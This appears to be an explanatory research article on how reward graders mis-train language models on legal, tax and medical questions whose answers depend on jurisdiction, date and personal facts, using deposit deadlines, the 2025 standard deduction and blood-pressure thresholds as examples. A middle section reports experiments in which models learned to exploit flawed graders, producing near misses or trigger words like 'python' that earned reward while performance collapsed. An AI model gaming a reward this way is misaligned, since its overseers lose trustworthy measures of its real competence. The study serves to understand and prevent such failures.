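# Rewarding legal, tax and medical advice when the right answer depends on place, date and personal circumstances

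## Why correct advice changes with place, date and person

People often ask language models about law, tax and health. Many of these questions have answers that anyone could look up, such as how many days a landlord has to return a deposit or which blood-pressure reading counts as high. But two people can type the same words and need different answers, depending on their context. Context includes the country or state whose rules apply (the jurisdiction), the date, and facts about the person that the question may leave out. A question is context-dependent if its correct answer changes when the context changes and the wording does not. An answer is locally correct if it is correct for the user's actual context.

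Developers train models partly by scoring their answers, and a score needs something to score against. That is where the trouble starts.

### How a reward trains a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a question, and each response gets a numerical score called the reward. The training process then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) to make high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. It repeats this for many thousands of questions.

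Response y to question q earns a reward r(q, y). Training pushes up the average of r over the training questions and the responses the model tends to give them. Many methods do this by comparing responses to the same question. If the model writes eight responses, of which three earn 1 and five earn 0, the average is 0.375. In the simplest version, training makes each of the three more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and each of the five less likely, in proportion to 0.375. If all eight earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

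The number comes from a grader, which is a program or another language model. For questions with a checkable answer, developers usually store a reference answer with the question, and the grader compares each response with it. If the question is how many days a leap year has, the reference is 366, and a few lines of code can look for that number in the response. Legal or medical advice comes in sentences, so the grader is more often a language model that takes the question, the response and the reference and checks whether the response agrees with the reference.

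Advice usually has more than one part worth checking, so developers write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one question. The grader judges each criterion met or not met. For example, a tenant leaving a flat in San Diego might ask about getting the deposit back. A rubric, with weights invented here, might give 6 points for the correct deadline, 3 for saying that the landlord must itemize any deductions, and 1 for saying what to do if the landlord misses the deadline. A response that meets only the first two criteria scores 9 out of 10, which gives a reward of 0.9.

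None of this arithmetic depends on whether the reference answer is true for the person asking. The grader has the question, the response and whatever the developer stored. If the developer stored California's deadline, an answer that is correct for New York will lose the reward.

### Place: the deadline for returning a deposit

Most American tenants pay a deposit against damage and unpaid rent, and get it back, less any deductions, after they move out. State law sets the deadline for returning it. California landlords have 21 days, according to the California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. The statute behind the guide, section 1950.5 of the Civil Code, has the same figure in its latest amended form, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 414*. Texas landlords have until the 30th day after the tenant surrenders the premises, under section 92.103 of the Property Code, published by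 the Texas Legislature. The legal reference site FindLaw also gives 30 days. New York landlords have 14 days under section 7-108 of the General Obligations Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*.

Following the wrong state's rule can be expensive. A New York landlord who misses the 14-day deadline forfeits any right to keep part of the deposit. A court applied this rule in a decision on the New York State Unified Court System's site, after a landlord had sent neither the itemized statement nor the money in time. So a New York landlord who follows California's rule and mails a list of deductions on day 20 can't keep any of the deposit, however bad the damage, while the same list would be ten days early in Texas.

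The correct answer here depends mainly on the state, but other details matter too. In Texas, the landlord doesn't have to return the deposit until the tenant provides a forwarding address in writing, though a tenant who forgets keeps the right to the money. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3190* gives landlords 60 days under a commercial lease. New York's 14-day rule excludes rent-controlled units and several kinds of retirement and care housing, although a companion section on the New York State Senate's site applies the same 14 days to some units that section 7-108 does not cover. In California, a landlord who has a good reason for not finishing repairs within the 21 days can send a good-faith estimate, but must send the receipts within 14 days of completing the work. A grader that only searched a California answer for the number 14 might mistake this period for New York's deadline.

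A statute can also be amended in a way that leaves a particular rule unchanged. An older copy of the California section, hosted by the Santa Clara County Superior Court, has the 21-day deadline at subdivision (g)(1). The current text has it at (h)(1), because subdivision (g) is now a rule about photographing the unit. A later amendment, in 2025, kept the 21 days but made electronic return of the money the default where the tenant paid electronically. A reference answer written from the older copy would still be right about the deadline, but wrong about the citation and out of date on the method of payment.

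### Date: the standard deduction for 2025

Tax figures change more often, usually on a schedule. The standard deduction is the amount a US taxpayer can subtract from income before federal income tax applies, without listing individual expenses. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) adjusts it for inflation each year. The IRS's *Standard Deduction* lists the amount for a single filer as $12,950 for 2022, $13,850 for 2023 and $14,600 for 2024.

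The US federal standard deduction for 2025 changed partway through the year. The IRS (2024) announced its adjustments for 2025 on October 22, 2024, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported the amounts as $15,000 for single filers, $30,000 for couples who file jointly and $22,500 for heads of household (broadly, unmarried people who support a dependant). The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act, which became law on July 4, 2025, raised these amounts. The IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions* lists them as $15,750, $31,500 and $23,625. The new amounts apply to the whole of 2025, including the six months before the Act became law.

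| Filing status | 2025, as announced in October 2024 | 2025, after the law of July 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | $15,000 | $15,750 | $16,100 |
| Married, filing jointly | $30,000 | $31,500 | $32,200 |
| Head of household | $22,500 | $23,625 | $24,150 |

"The date" therefore means both the tax year the question is about and the day on which someone answers it. For 2024, only the tax year matters now. The answer for a single filer is $14,600 whether the question comes in 2025 or in 2030. For 2025, both matter. An adviser who said $15,000 in March 2025 was right, but one who says it today is $750 short, which means $165 of extra tax for someone who pays 22% on their last dollar of income. The old announcement is still online, under a notice that it may not reflect current law. Anyone who writes reference answers from it will get the 2025 figure wrong, even though the source is official.

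People also leave out the tax year, because it seems obvious to them. Someone who asks in October 2026 what the standard deduction is could be planning for 2026 or finishing a 2025 return, which is due in the middle of the month with an extension. Even when a question names the year, the answer can depend on the person. The table covers only the basic amounts. Taxpayers who are blind or at least 65 get a higher standard deduction, and from 2025 through 2028 those 65 or older may also claim a separate deduction of up to $6,000, which shrinks at higher incomes.

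### Person and guideline body: high blood pressure

In medicine, the nearest equivalent to a legislature is the professional body that writes the guidelines that doctors in a country follow. Blood pressure is given as two numbers in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), the pressure when the heart beats over the pressure between beats. In the United States, stage 1 hypertension, the lowest level classed as high blood pressure, begins at 130 for the upper number or 80 for the lower. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) notes that these criteria have not changed since 2017. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) kept its threshold for hypertension at 140/90 and introduced a category of "elevated" blood pressure for readings of 120–139 over 70–89. In the United Kingdom, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence's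 2019 guideline also set the threshold at 140/90 for readings in a clinic, with an average of at least 135/85 at home or on a wearable monitor to confirm the diagnosis.

A man with a clinic reading of 134/84 has stage 1 hypertension in Boston, elevated blood pressure in Madrid, and neither label in Manchester. The European threshold for hypertension is 140/90 for readings in a doctor's office, as the European Society of Cardiology specifies, but 135/85 for readings at home. Somebody who types "is 137/86 high?" has left out both the country and where the reading was taken.

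Correct medical advice also depends on the patient's physical condition. Lisinopril, a common tablet for high blood pressure, is a reasonable first choice for many adults, but not during pregnancy. It is an ACE inhibitor, a class of drugs that can injure or kill a fetus, and its US label carries a boxed warning about this. Doctors also start people with badly impaired kidneys on a lower dose. The American Heart Association's *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (2025) lists new recommendations for pregnancy and for chronic kidney disease among its main updates. According to the association's *Top Things to Know*, doctors should use tablets, outside hospital, to treat patients who have a reading above 180/120 but no signs of acute organ damage. This advice applies only to "nonpregnant individuals", so a response that repeats it without that restriction is dangerous for some readers.

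Personal facts are harder to obtain than places or dates. Nearly every tenant can name the state they rented in, but a woman may not yet know that she is pregnant, and many people with reduced kidney function have never had the blood test that would show it. The correct answer will sometimes depend on a fact the user couldn't supply even if asked.

### What context settles and what it leaves open

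In all the examples so far, the answers stop conflicting once someone supplies the missing facts. A lawyer in Albany and a lawyer in Austin may give different answers about deposits, but each would give the other's answer if told that the flat was in the other's state. A reward can handle such questions with a stored answer, provided the developer stores the context with it. These questions are the main subject here.

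But competent authorities sometimes disagree about the same person in the same place on the same day, and blood pressure is again an example. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the cardiologists' 2017 US guideline, and in 2022 it recommended a standard treatment target of below 140/90, which is higher than the cardiologists' target. An American patient at 134/84 could see a cardiologist and a family doctor in the same week and get different advice, with each doctor following a respectable guideline. More facts about the patient might narrow the gap, but they would not settle which body a grader should follow. The reference answer should say that the authorities differ and state what each recommends.

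Some apparent disagreements between authorities turn out to depend on context. Two federal appeals courts may read the same tax provision in opposite ways, but under a rule it adopted in *Golsen* (1970), the US Tax Court follows the appeals court that would hear the particular taxpayer's appeal. For a taxpayer whose case is headed to the Tax Court, which of the two readings applies therefore depends on where the taxpayer lives. The European and American definitions of hypertension work in much the same way. The two bodies behind them disagree about which threshold is better medicine, but they agree on what a doctor in Madrid will call a reading of 134/84, because that doctor will use the European definition.

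Some questions are about values, and two advisers who agree on every law, guideline and probability could still disagree on them because they weigh things differently. Examples are whether a tenant should sue a landlord who was kind to her during an illness and is now a week late with the deposit, and whether a man of 80 should take a tablet that somewhat lowers his risk of stroke but makes him dizzy. No reference answer can settle such questions, and a developer who writes one anyway rewards the model for sharing the developer's preferences.

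### The running example

The calculations in later sections use one question. A user writes that a tenant has just moved out and asks how long the landlord has to return the deposit, but doesn't name the state. The calculations assume an ordinary residential lease covered by its state's main rule, a tenant who has already given a forwarding address in writing, and current law, so that only the state varies. They also assume that every user who sends this message is in one of three states, in the shares below, which are invented for illustration.

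| State | Share of users (invented) | Deadline | Last day if the tenant leaves on March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 50% | 21 days | March 22 |
| Texas | 30% | 30 days | March 31 |
| New York | 20% | 14 days | March 15 |

Averaging the deadlines from different places does not give a correct answer. The average weighted by users is 0.5 × 21 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 14 = 22.3 days, which is not the legal deadline anywhere. A California landlord who waited that long would miss the state's 21-day deadline.

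Some cautious advice is correct whichever of the three states the user lives in. A landlord who pays within 14 days is on time in all of them, and a tenant who has heard nothing after 30 days can be sure the deadline has passed. But each statement is useful to one side and nearly useless to the other. A New York tenant who waits the full 30 days before complaining has waited 16 days longer than she needed to. In this example, a response therefore counts as locally correct only if it gives the actual deadline for the user's state. If the user hasn't named the state, a model can ask for it, assume one and say so, or list all three deadlines, and the reward determines which of these it learns to do.

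## What a single reference answer teaches a model

Training usually works despite some grading errors. If a grader rejects one correct response in five at random, the model learns more slowly, but if the grader rejects every correct response to a Texan, the model learns to give Texans the wrong answer, even if the grader's overall error rate looks tolerable.

### Random grading errors

Suppose that every response is either correct (r = 1) or wrong (r = 0), and that the grader errs at random. It gives 0 to a correct response with probability a, the false-negative rate, and 1 to a wrong response with probability b, the false-positive rate. A correct response then earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b. One formula covers both cases:

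expected reward = b + (1 − a − b) × r

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* and build their method on it. In their main experiments with artificial errors, a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, so a correct response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. A model that is right for half its users averages 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.45, and one that is right for all of them averages 0.8. The errors shrink the better model's lead from 0.5 to 0.35. If a + b equals 1, the reward carries no information about correctness. If a + b is above 1, wrong responses score higher than correct ones.

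The effect of training therefore depends on 1 − a − b. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training will drive out wrong answers when this quantity is positive, drift when it is zero, and amplify wrong answers when it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. Models can tolerate a lot of random error while the quantity stays positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions. The model still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on the maths benchmark MATH-500, against 75.85% with no flips. But a different model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong, even though the formula predicts slow learning at worst.

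The formula also assumes that a and b are the same for every question and response, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption doesn't hold for the deposit question.

### Errors that follow the user's state

In the running example, the user doesn't name the state. Suppose the model can see the state in the user's account data, but the grader can't, and neither could the person who wrote the reference answer, "21 days". With the invented shares from before (50% of users in California, 30% in Texas, 20% in New York), the rewards are as follows.

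| What the model answers | Average reward | Users who get their own state's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days to everyone | 1.0 | 50% |
| 30 days to Texans, 21 to everyone else | 0.7 | 80% |
| Each state's own deadline | 0.5 | 100% |

A model that learns the Texas deadline gives correct advice to another 30% of users, but its reward falls by 0.3. Learning New York's deadline lowers its reward by another 0.2. The model that gives the correct deadline for each state then earns half the reward of one that ignores the user's state.

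Someone who checked the grader's overall error rate could easily miss this. Suppose (again inventing the numbers) that the check uses responses from a model that, in every state, answers 21 days, 30 days, 14 days or some other number a quarter of the time each. One response in four is correct in each state. The grader accepts all the correct responses to Californians and rejects those to everyone else, so a is 0.5. It accepts a wrong response only when a Texan or a New Yorker gets "21 days". That is a third of the wrong responses in those two states and none in California, so b is 1/6.

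| Users | a | b | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| California | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Texas | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| New York | 1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

The grader in the first row looks mediocre but should still produce slow, successful learning. The last two rows are in the region where training amplifies wrong answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a similar problem in programming, where automatic tests accept some faulty programs. The errors looked harmless on average, but close to half of the reward given by mistake went to programs with real bugs, and these clustered on tasks that a check could have flagged in advance. The paper concludes that "averages are the wrong resolution" for checking a reward.

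Collecting more data doesn't help. When scoring errors are random, they average out over enough responses. Correct answers settle near 0.8 and wrong ones near 0.1, and the difference becomes easier to detect. But a response that tells a Texan "30 days" scores 0 every time, so extra data only strengthens the evidence for the wrong ordering.

Correcting for the grader's known error rates doesn't solve the problem either. One correction that Cai and colleagues propose subtracts b from each reward and divides the result by 1 − a − b. With the overall rates from the table, a reward of 1 becomes 2.5 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.5. The Texan who got the right answer now contributes −0.5 and the one who got the wrong answer contributes 2.5, so the correction widens the gap between the two rewards but still gives the wrong answer the higher one.

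A more hopeful experiment in the same paper used a false-negative rate that depended on how the model formatted its answer, at 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, with a false-positive rate of 0.2 throughout. Without correction, a small maths model's average score across six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. With the paper's two corrections, it reached 31.2% and 31.9%. So corrections can work even when errors follow a pattern. But in that experiment a correct response in the worst format still had a 55% chance of being accepted, against 20% for a wrong one, whereas a correct response to a Texan is always rejected under the single reference answer.

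### Comparing responses to the same message

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, subtracts the group's average from each reward, as in the earlier worked example, and then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are. The result is called the advantage, and a positive one makes the response more likely. Gupta and Joshi give it as:

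advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

(The formula normally has a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which makes no difference here.)

Suppose a Texan asks the question and the model can see which state they are in. Three of the eight responses correctly say 30 days, and five say 21. The reference answer is 21 days, so the three correct responses get a reward of 0 and the five wrong ones get 1. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, which gives each correct response an advantage of −1.29 and each wrong one +0.77. Training on these advantages makes the model more likely to say 21 the next time a Texan asks.

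Responses to Californians can't offset this within the group, because the method never compares them with responses to Texans. They also soon stop contributing to training. Once all eight responses to a Californian say 21 days, they all earn 1 and every advantage is zero. After that, anything the model still learns from the deposit question comes from responses to Texans and New Yorkers, which earn more for giving the wrong deadline.

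A model that already gives the right Texas deadline is partly protected, because if all eight responses give 30 days, they all earn 0 and don't change the model. But if one of the eight gives 21, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. When fewer responses make the mistake, each one gets a larger advantage, so the method pushes the model harder towards it. Gupta and Joshi argue more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

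### Experiments with mistaken graders

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a grader's errors follow a pattern. They trained two small models on sums with several decimal numbers, where the true answer is easy to compute, and planted one kind of error at a time in the grader.

Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a grader that rejected correct answers in one common format, because the models learned to avoid that format and then kept improving. Wrongly accepted answers were more damaging. When the grader accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them, and progress stopped by about step 50, when almost every response was earning the full reward. A grader that accepted anything containing the word "Certainly" also kept the models from reaching their potential. When the word was "python" instead, performance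 collapsed from 85.6% to 0.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. The overall error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and a model could collapse even when the grader had at first accepted very few wrong answers.

The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model already produced it before training. For "21 days", the extra reward is large, because on a Texas question it earns 1 while the correct answer earns 0. How often a model says "21 days" before training depends on the model, but one that knows California's law best will probably say it often.

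From this, the model might learn only to answer "21 days" to questions about deposits, or it might learn to ignore the state in the account data, which would also spoil its answers about eviction notices and sales tax. In the "python" experiment, the models began writing code-like text and finishing with an arbitrary number, so they had learned a whole way of answering rather than just adding the word to an otherwise normal solution. That makes the second possibility plausible if many reference answers share the same fault, but math problems are very different from tenancy law, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

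The closest experiment to a mistaken reference gives a milder result. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers in maths with wrong answers produced by a language model. Gupta and Joshi report that even replacing every reference lowered the score on MATH-500 by only 9 percentage points. This may be partly because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references were right. MATH-500 also tests models on new problems, and a model can get better at algebra in general while learning false answers to particular exercises. But a tenant in Texas will ask the same question the developer trained the model on, so she will get the false answer.

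### How a default jurisdiction forms

When a prompt doesn't show where the user lives, a model can only give a single answer by guessing the location, and a reference answer of 21 days trains it to guess California. California becomes its default jurisdiction, the place whose rules it applies when the user names none.

If the model must give one answer, this happens to be the best guess in the example, because it is right for half the users. But a bad default can earn the same reward. If the reference's writer lived in Albany and stored "14 days", a model that told everyone 14 days would also earn 1.0, while being right for one user in five. The place the writer had in mind determines the default, regardless of where the users are.

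A default can be reasonable if everyone knows about it. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) built *LEXAM*, a benchmark of 7,537 questions from law exams at the University of Zurich, and instructed the models they tested to assume Swiss law unless the question mentions another. A student sitting the same exam would assume this without being told. Problems arise when the reference answer relies on a default that the question doesn't imply and the user doesn't assume.

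### Grading instructions that protect the reference

So far the grader has only compared numbers. A language model used as a grader has learned some law from its training data, and it might identify 30 days as correct in Texas. Its instructions determine whether it can use this when grading.

The open questions in LEXam come with reference answers written by professors, and Fan and colleagues use language models to score how closely each response matches them, from 0 to 1. Their prompt tells the judge to "assume the reference answer includes all information necessary for a perfect response." The judge must generally penalise any deviation from the reference or addition to it, unless it is certain that the material is both legally correct and relevant. However, where the professor has marked a point as open, the judge should accept a sound argument in either direction.

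These rules make sense for an exam, where the professor has fixed the facts and the law. They stop a student or a model from earning marks by listing everything that might be relevant. LEXam is a benchmark, and its prompt was designed to measure models, not to train them.

A developer who copied the wording into a training reward for ordinary users would make the deposit problem worse. If a response to a Texan gives the 30-day deadline and cites the Texas Property Code, the judge has to deduct marks under its instructions, even if it recognizes the answer as correct Texas law, because it lacks the account data that would show Texas law is relevant. If the response also says that California's deadline is 21 days, it contains the reference answer but could still lose marks for the Texas material.

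Fan and colleagues then take the lowest of the scores from three different judges, which makes the grading even stricter. If each judge independently had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of accepting a correct addition, all three would accept it only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models used as judges are worth about two independent votes, so the chance of all three accepting the addition would be between 51% and 80%.

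The legal experts who checked the LEXam judges were told not to penalise additional content if it was legally sound, whereas the automated judge must be certain before it leaves an addition unpenalised. The difference doesn't seem to have mattered much for the exams, since on a sample of 50 answers the three-judge combination passed a statistical test of whether it could stand in for the experts. But the experts had also seen the judge's prompt, and exam questions usually leave little doubt about which country's law applies. The test therefore gives little information about how the same judges would treat a correct answer for a place the reference doesn't cover.

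### Models already know some places better

The deposit example assumed that the model has learned every state's deadline and that only the reward causes errors. But models learn the law of some places better than others.

Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, took 100 legal problems from a Reddit advice forum, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They rewrote each one to remove obvious signs of where it came from. They put every problem to three leading models of late 2024, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, setting it once each in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. The researchers sampled ten responses each time and kept the most common one, leaving 900 to check. Two lawyers looked up the cited provisions and recorded a hallucination wherever the summary didn't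 match the law.

| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucinations only | Any hallucination, housing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 55% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 79% |

The first column overstates how often the advice was wrong, because it includes minor citation errors. In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly answered a California deposit question with 21 days but cited the statute's old subdivision for the deadline, which the lawyers counted as a minor hallucination. Major errors are a better measure of the gap, and they were nearly twice as common for Sydney as for Los Angeles. The models are now about two years old, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

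The prompts named the city, so wrong assumptions about location don't explain the gap. Curran and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more text about some laws than others, and point to two Australian statutes as evidence. Hallucinations appeared in 39% of responses that cited the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole country, and in all 32 responses that cited the tenancy act of one state, New South Wales. Los Angeles may also have been easier because California keeps its law in a few large codes. The responses cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London.

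*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern within American law. It tested three models, now long superseded, on specific questions about randomly chosen federal court cases. The models hallucinated from 69% (ChatGPT 3.5) to 88% (Llama 2) of the time. They did better on newer cases, better-known cases and more prominent jurisdictions. The paper calls this a legal "monoculture", in which models repeat an overly uniform version of the law.

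Neither study shows that rewards caused these gaps. Curran and colleagues say they did not try to establish a cause, and neither paper measured the same model before and after training on rewards. Differences in the amount of text about each place could explain the gaps even if the reward had no flaws.

Differences in a model's accuracy between places affect what a reward can teach it, even when the reference answer is correct for the user. Suppose a model gives the right deadline in half its responses for a familiar state and in 5% for an unfamiliar one. A group of eight responses will almost always contain at least one correct answer for the familiar state. For the unfamiliar state, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. In the other 66% of groups, every response earns 0, so the model learns nothing from them about the state where it most needs to improve.

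## Sorting the questions and writing the context into them

The number of days in a leap year is the same in Texas and New York, so a question about it needs only one reference answer. A developer with thousands of training questions needs a quick way to pick out the ones whose answers depend on context, like the one about the deposit, because only those need extra work.

### The substitution test

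In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) treat a question as dependent on place if it could plausibly have a different correct answer in another region because the local rules differ. They built this test for a benchmark of more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, most of them from school, university and professional exams in 86 countries.

Whoever applies the test doesn't need to know the answers. Someone who doesn't know the deadline for Texas landlords can still guess that California's is different.

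Romanou and colleagues sort questions into four categories.

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | The answer is the same everywhere | Mathematics, physical laws, how a drug works |
| Region-conditional | The same question can have different answers in different regions | Speed limits, voting ages, tax thresholds, prescription rules |
| Region-anchored | The question is about one region and has one widely documented answer | Capitals, heads of state, major wars |
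| Region-embedded | The question is about one region and has one answer, found mainly in local sources | Folk customs, regional cooking, lesser-known local figures |

The region-conditional label takes priority over the others, and it applies to any question about a particular country's law, even one that names the country. "How long does a Texas landlord have to return a deposit?" and "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" are therefore both region-conditional, although only the second is missing context. A developer also has to check whether the wording already settles the context.

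The category also covers disputed historical events and religious or political positions, where the accepted answer depends on the national curriculum. Adding a country's name to such a question shows whose view the exam board wanted, but doesn't make that view correct. Romanou and colleagues warn that scoring answers against it can present "a single authority's view as fact." A developer should therefore separate these questions from ones about deadlines and tax thresholds.

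### How reliable the labels are

Because 220,000 questions are too many to sort by hand, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, sort them. They then asked two experts in AI to label a sample of 100 questions, 25 from each category, without seeing the model's labels.

They measured agreement in two ways. Raw agreement is the share of questions that get the same label from both labellers. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for luck:

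kappa = (raw agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With four equally common categories, two people labelling at random would agree about a quarter of the time. A raw agreement of 0.760 then gives a kappa of about (0.76 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.68, close to the paper's exact figure of 0.676.

The paper's main text gives 0.760 and 0.676 as the agreement between people and the model, but the appendix gives them as the agreement between the two people. The appendix is probably right, since it also says that the two people agreed on 76 of the 100 questions. It puts the model's average agreement with them at 0.795, with a kappa of 0.727. On the 76 questions where the two people agreed, the model matched them on 68 (89.5%).

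On either reading, the labelling model is about as consistent as a person, but people disagree on roughly one question in four. The overall figure also treats all mistakes alike, though some do more harm to a reward than others. Wrongly flagging a question as context-dependent wastes a few minutes of checking, whereas labelling a context-dependent question as region-agnostic gives it a single reference answer, which trains the model being trained to assume a default jurisdiction. It therefore makes sense to flag doubtful cases, and the labelling prompt helps by requiring the labelling model to rate its confidence as high, medium or low.

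Region-dependent medical questions are probably the easiest to miss. The answer to "At what reading does high blood pressure begin?" is different in Boston and in Madrid, but the question looks like physiology, which the prompt lists with anatomy among the typical region-agnostic subjects.

### Wrong answers that are right somewhere else

Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that current models lack, by finding questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in both the original language and English. They excluded region-conditional questions because a model can fail them by applying the wrong jurisdiction's rule.

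For example, a model that answers "21 days" to a Texan may never have learned the Texas deadline, or it may have learned all 50 states' deadlines and given California's. These problems have different remedies, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which one the model needs. Leaving these questions out barely changed the share of questions that no model seemed able to answer, which was 13.6% without them and 13.4% with them.

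The benchmark includes an English translation of every question. On region-conditional questions, where the answer depends on the country, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75.9% in the original language and 67.7% in English, a drop of 8.2 points. On region-agnostic questions it scored 77.0% and 76.0%, a drop of 1 point. This suggests that the language of a question is a clue to the country, and that translation removes the clue.

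That is an inference, though, and the other results make it look weaker. The table shows how many percentage points each of the four commercial models lost when the questions were in English.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-conditional | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.6 | 8.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | 0.4 | 6.8 |

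All four models lost more on region-conditional than on region-agnostic questions, but for three of them the difference was only 1.5 to 2.4 points. Those three lost most on region-embedded questions, which have one fixed answer, so a clue about which country's answer to give shouldn't matter much. The prompt also named the country in both languages. The models may recall local facts better in the language they learned them in, or GPT-5.5's translations may have lost some of the meaning. Most of the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), by contrast, did better on region-conditional questions in English.

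The language of a question is at best a poor clue to which law applies. Spanish questions in the benchmark come from 20 countries, and a question in English could come from a tenant in Texas or one in New York. A tenant who writes in Spanish from Houston needs Texas law, not Mexico's. It is safest for a developer who translates local exam questions into English for training to write the country into each one.

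### Dates and personal facts

The same test works for time, by checking whether the correct answer could change if someone asked the question in another year. The categories in INCLUDE-2.0 don't cover this. The labelling prompt lists heads of state among the region-anchored facts, which are supposed to have one fixed answer, but who France's president is depends on when someone asks.

A developer who varies only the place can also miss tax questions whose answers depend on the date. The federal standard deduction is the same in all 50 states, so a set of questions for American users could pass a state-by-state check and still go out of date every January. For 2025, the developer has to vary the date on which the answer is given as well as the tax year.

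A question depends on personal facts if two people asking it in the same place on the same day could need different answers. How lisinopril lowers blood pressure has the same answer for everyone, but whether to take it depends partly on whether the person is pregnant, because the drug can injure a fetus. Since both questions are about the same drug, the labelling prompt rightly instructs the model to classify a question by what someone must know to answer it, not by the nouns in it.

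Which personal facts matter also depends on the place. Rent control matters to the deposit deadline in New York, and a written forwarding address matters in Texas. After choosing a state, a developer therefore has to run the personal test again under that state's law. Nobody can list every fact that might matter, so a practical stopping point is when a lawyer or doctor who reads the question can't think of a likely fact that would change the answer.

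### Naming the context in the question

The simplest fix is to write the missing facts into the question so that only one answer is correct. "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" becomes three questions, one each for California, Texas and New York, all dated October 2026 and each with its own reference answer. If the three questions appear in training in the same invented proportions as the users, the rewards change as follows.

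| What the model answers | Average reward, one reference of 21 days | Average reward, state named in the question |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days to everyone | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 30 days to Texans, 21 to everyone else | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Each state's own deadline | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The reward now equals the share of users who get their own state's deadline, so learning the law of another state raises it.

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used a looser version of this repair. Legal and finance professionals, 182 in all, wrote its 1,100 tasks, each with a rubric. According to an automatic classifier, the tasks covered 114 countries and dependencies and 47 US states and territories. The project encouraged the professionals to hint at the jurisdiction where it mattered, partly to test reasoning about a particular place and partly to make the rubrics less subjective. If a question gave no place, a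 lawyer from Los Angeles would make 21 days a criterion, a lawyer from Houston would make it 30, and a reviewer would have no basis for choosing between them.

Akyürek and colleagues had another reason to put the user's location in the task. A chat model may get the location from its memory of earlier conversations or from account data, or it may default to the wrong jurisdiction. If the task includes the location, a grader doesn't have to guess which happened.

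A hint such as "my flat in Austin" is closer to how people write than a formal statement of the governing law, and it gives the model useful practice in working out that Texas law applies. But the hint has to be specific enough to show which law applies. "My flat in Kansas City" could be in Missouri or Kansas, so the developer should run the substitution test again on the finished question.

In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) turned a database of state eviction laws into 6,853 yes-or-no questions covering more than 50 US jurisdictions. Their prompts specify the jurisdiction and the year 2021. Most of the supporting statutes also date from 2021, but where that year's text wasn't available, the researchers used the most recent version they could get, so the law behind a reference answer may not match the date in the prompt.

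### How exams and tax tests fix the law

Exam writers have long dealt with this problem. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) produces the Uniform Bar Examination (UBE), which candidates take to become lawyers in many US jurisdictions, even though the law differs between them. For the essay questions, NCBE's *Instructions for Taking the MEE* (2017) requires UBE candidates to answer by "generally accepted fundamental legal principles". H2O's *Tanaka Criminal Law Casebook* quotes the same rule for the multiple-choice part, with an exception for questions that specify otherwise. The new version of the exam goes further. According to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Constructed Response Guide* (2025), its scenarios normally take place in the fictitious state of Franklin, where candidates should assume that certain federal rules and parts of a model commercial code apply.

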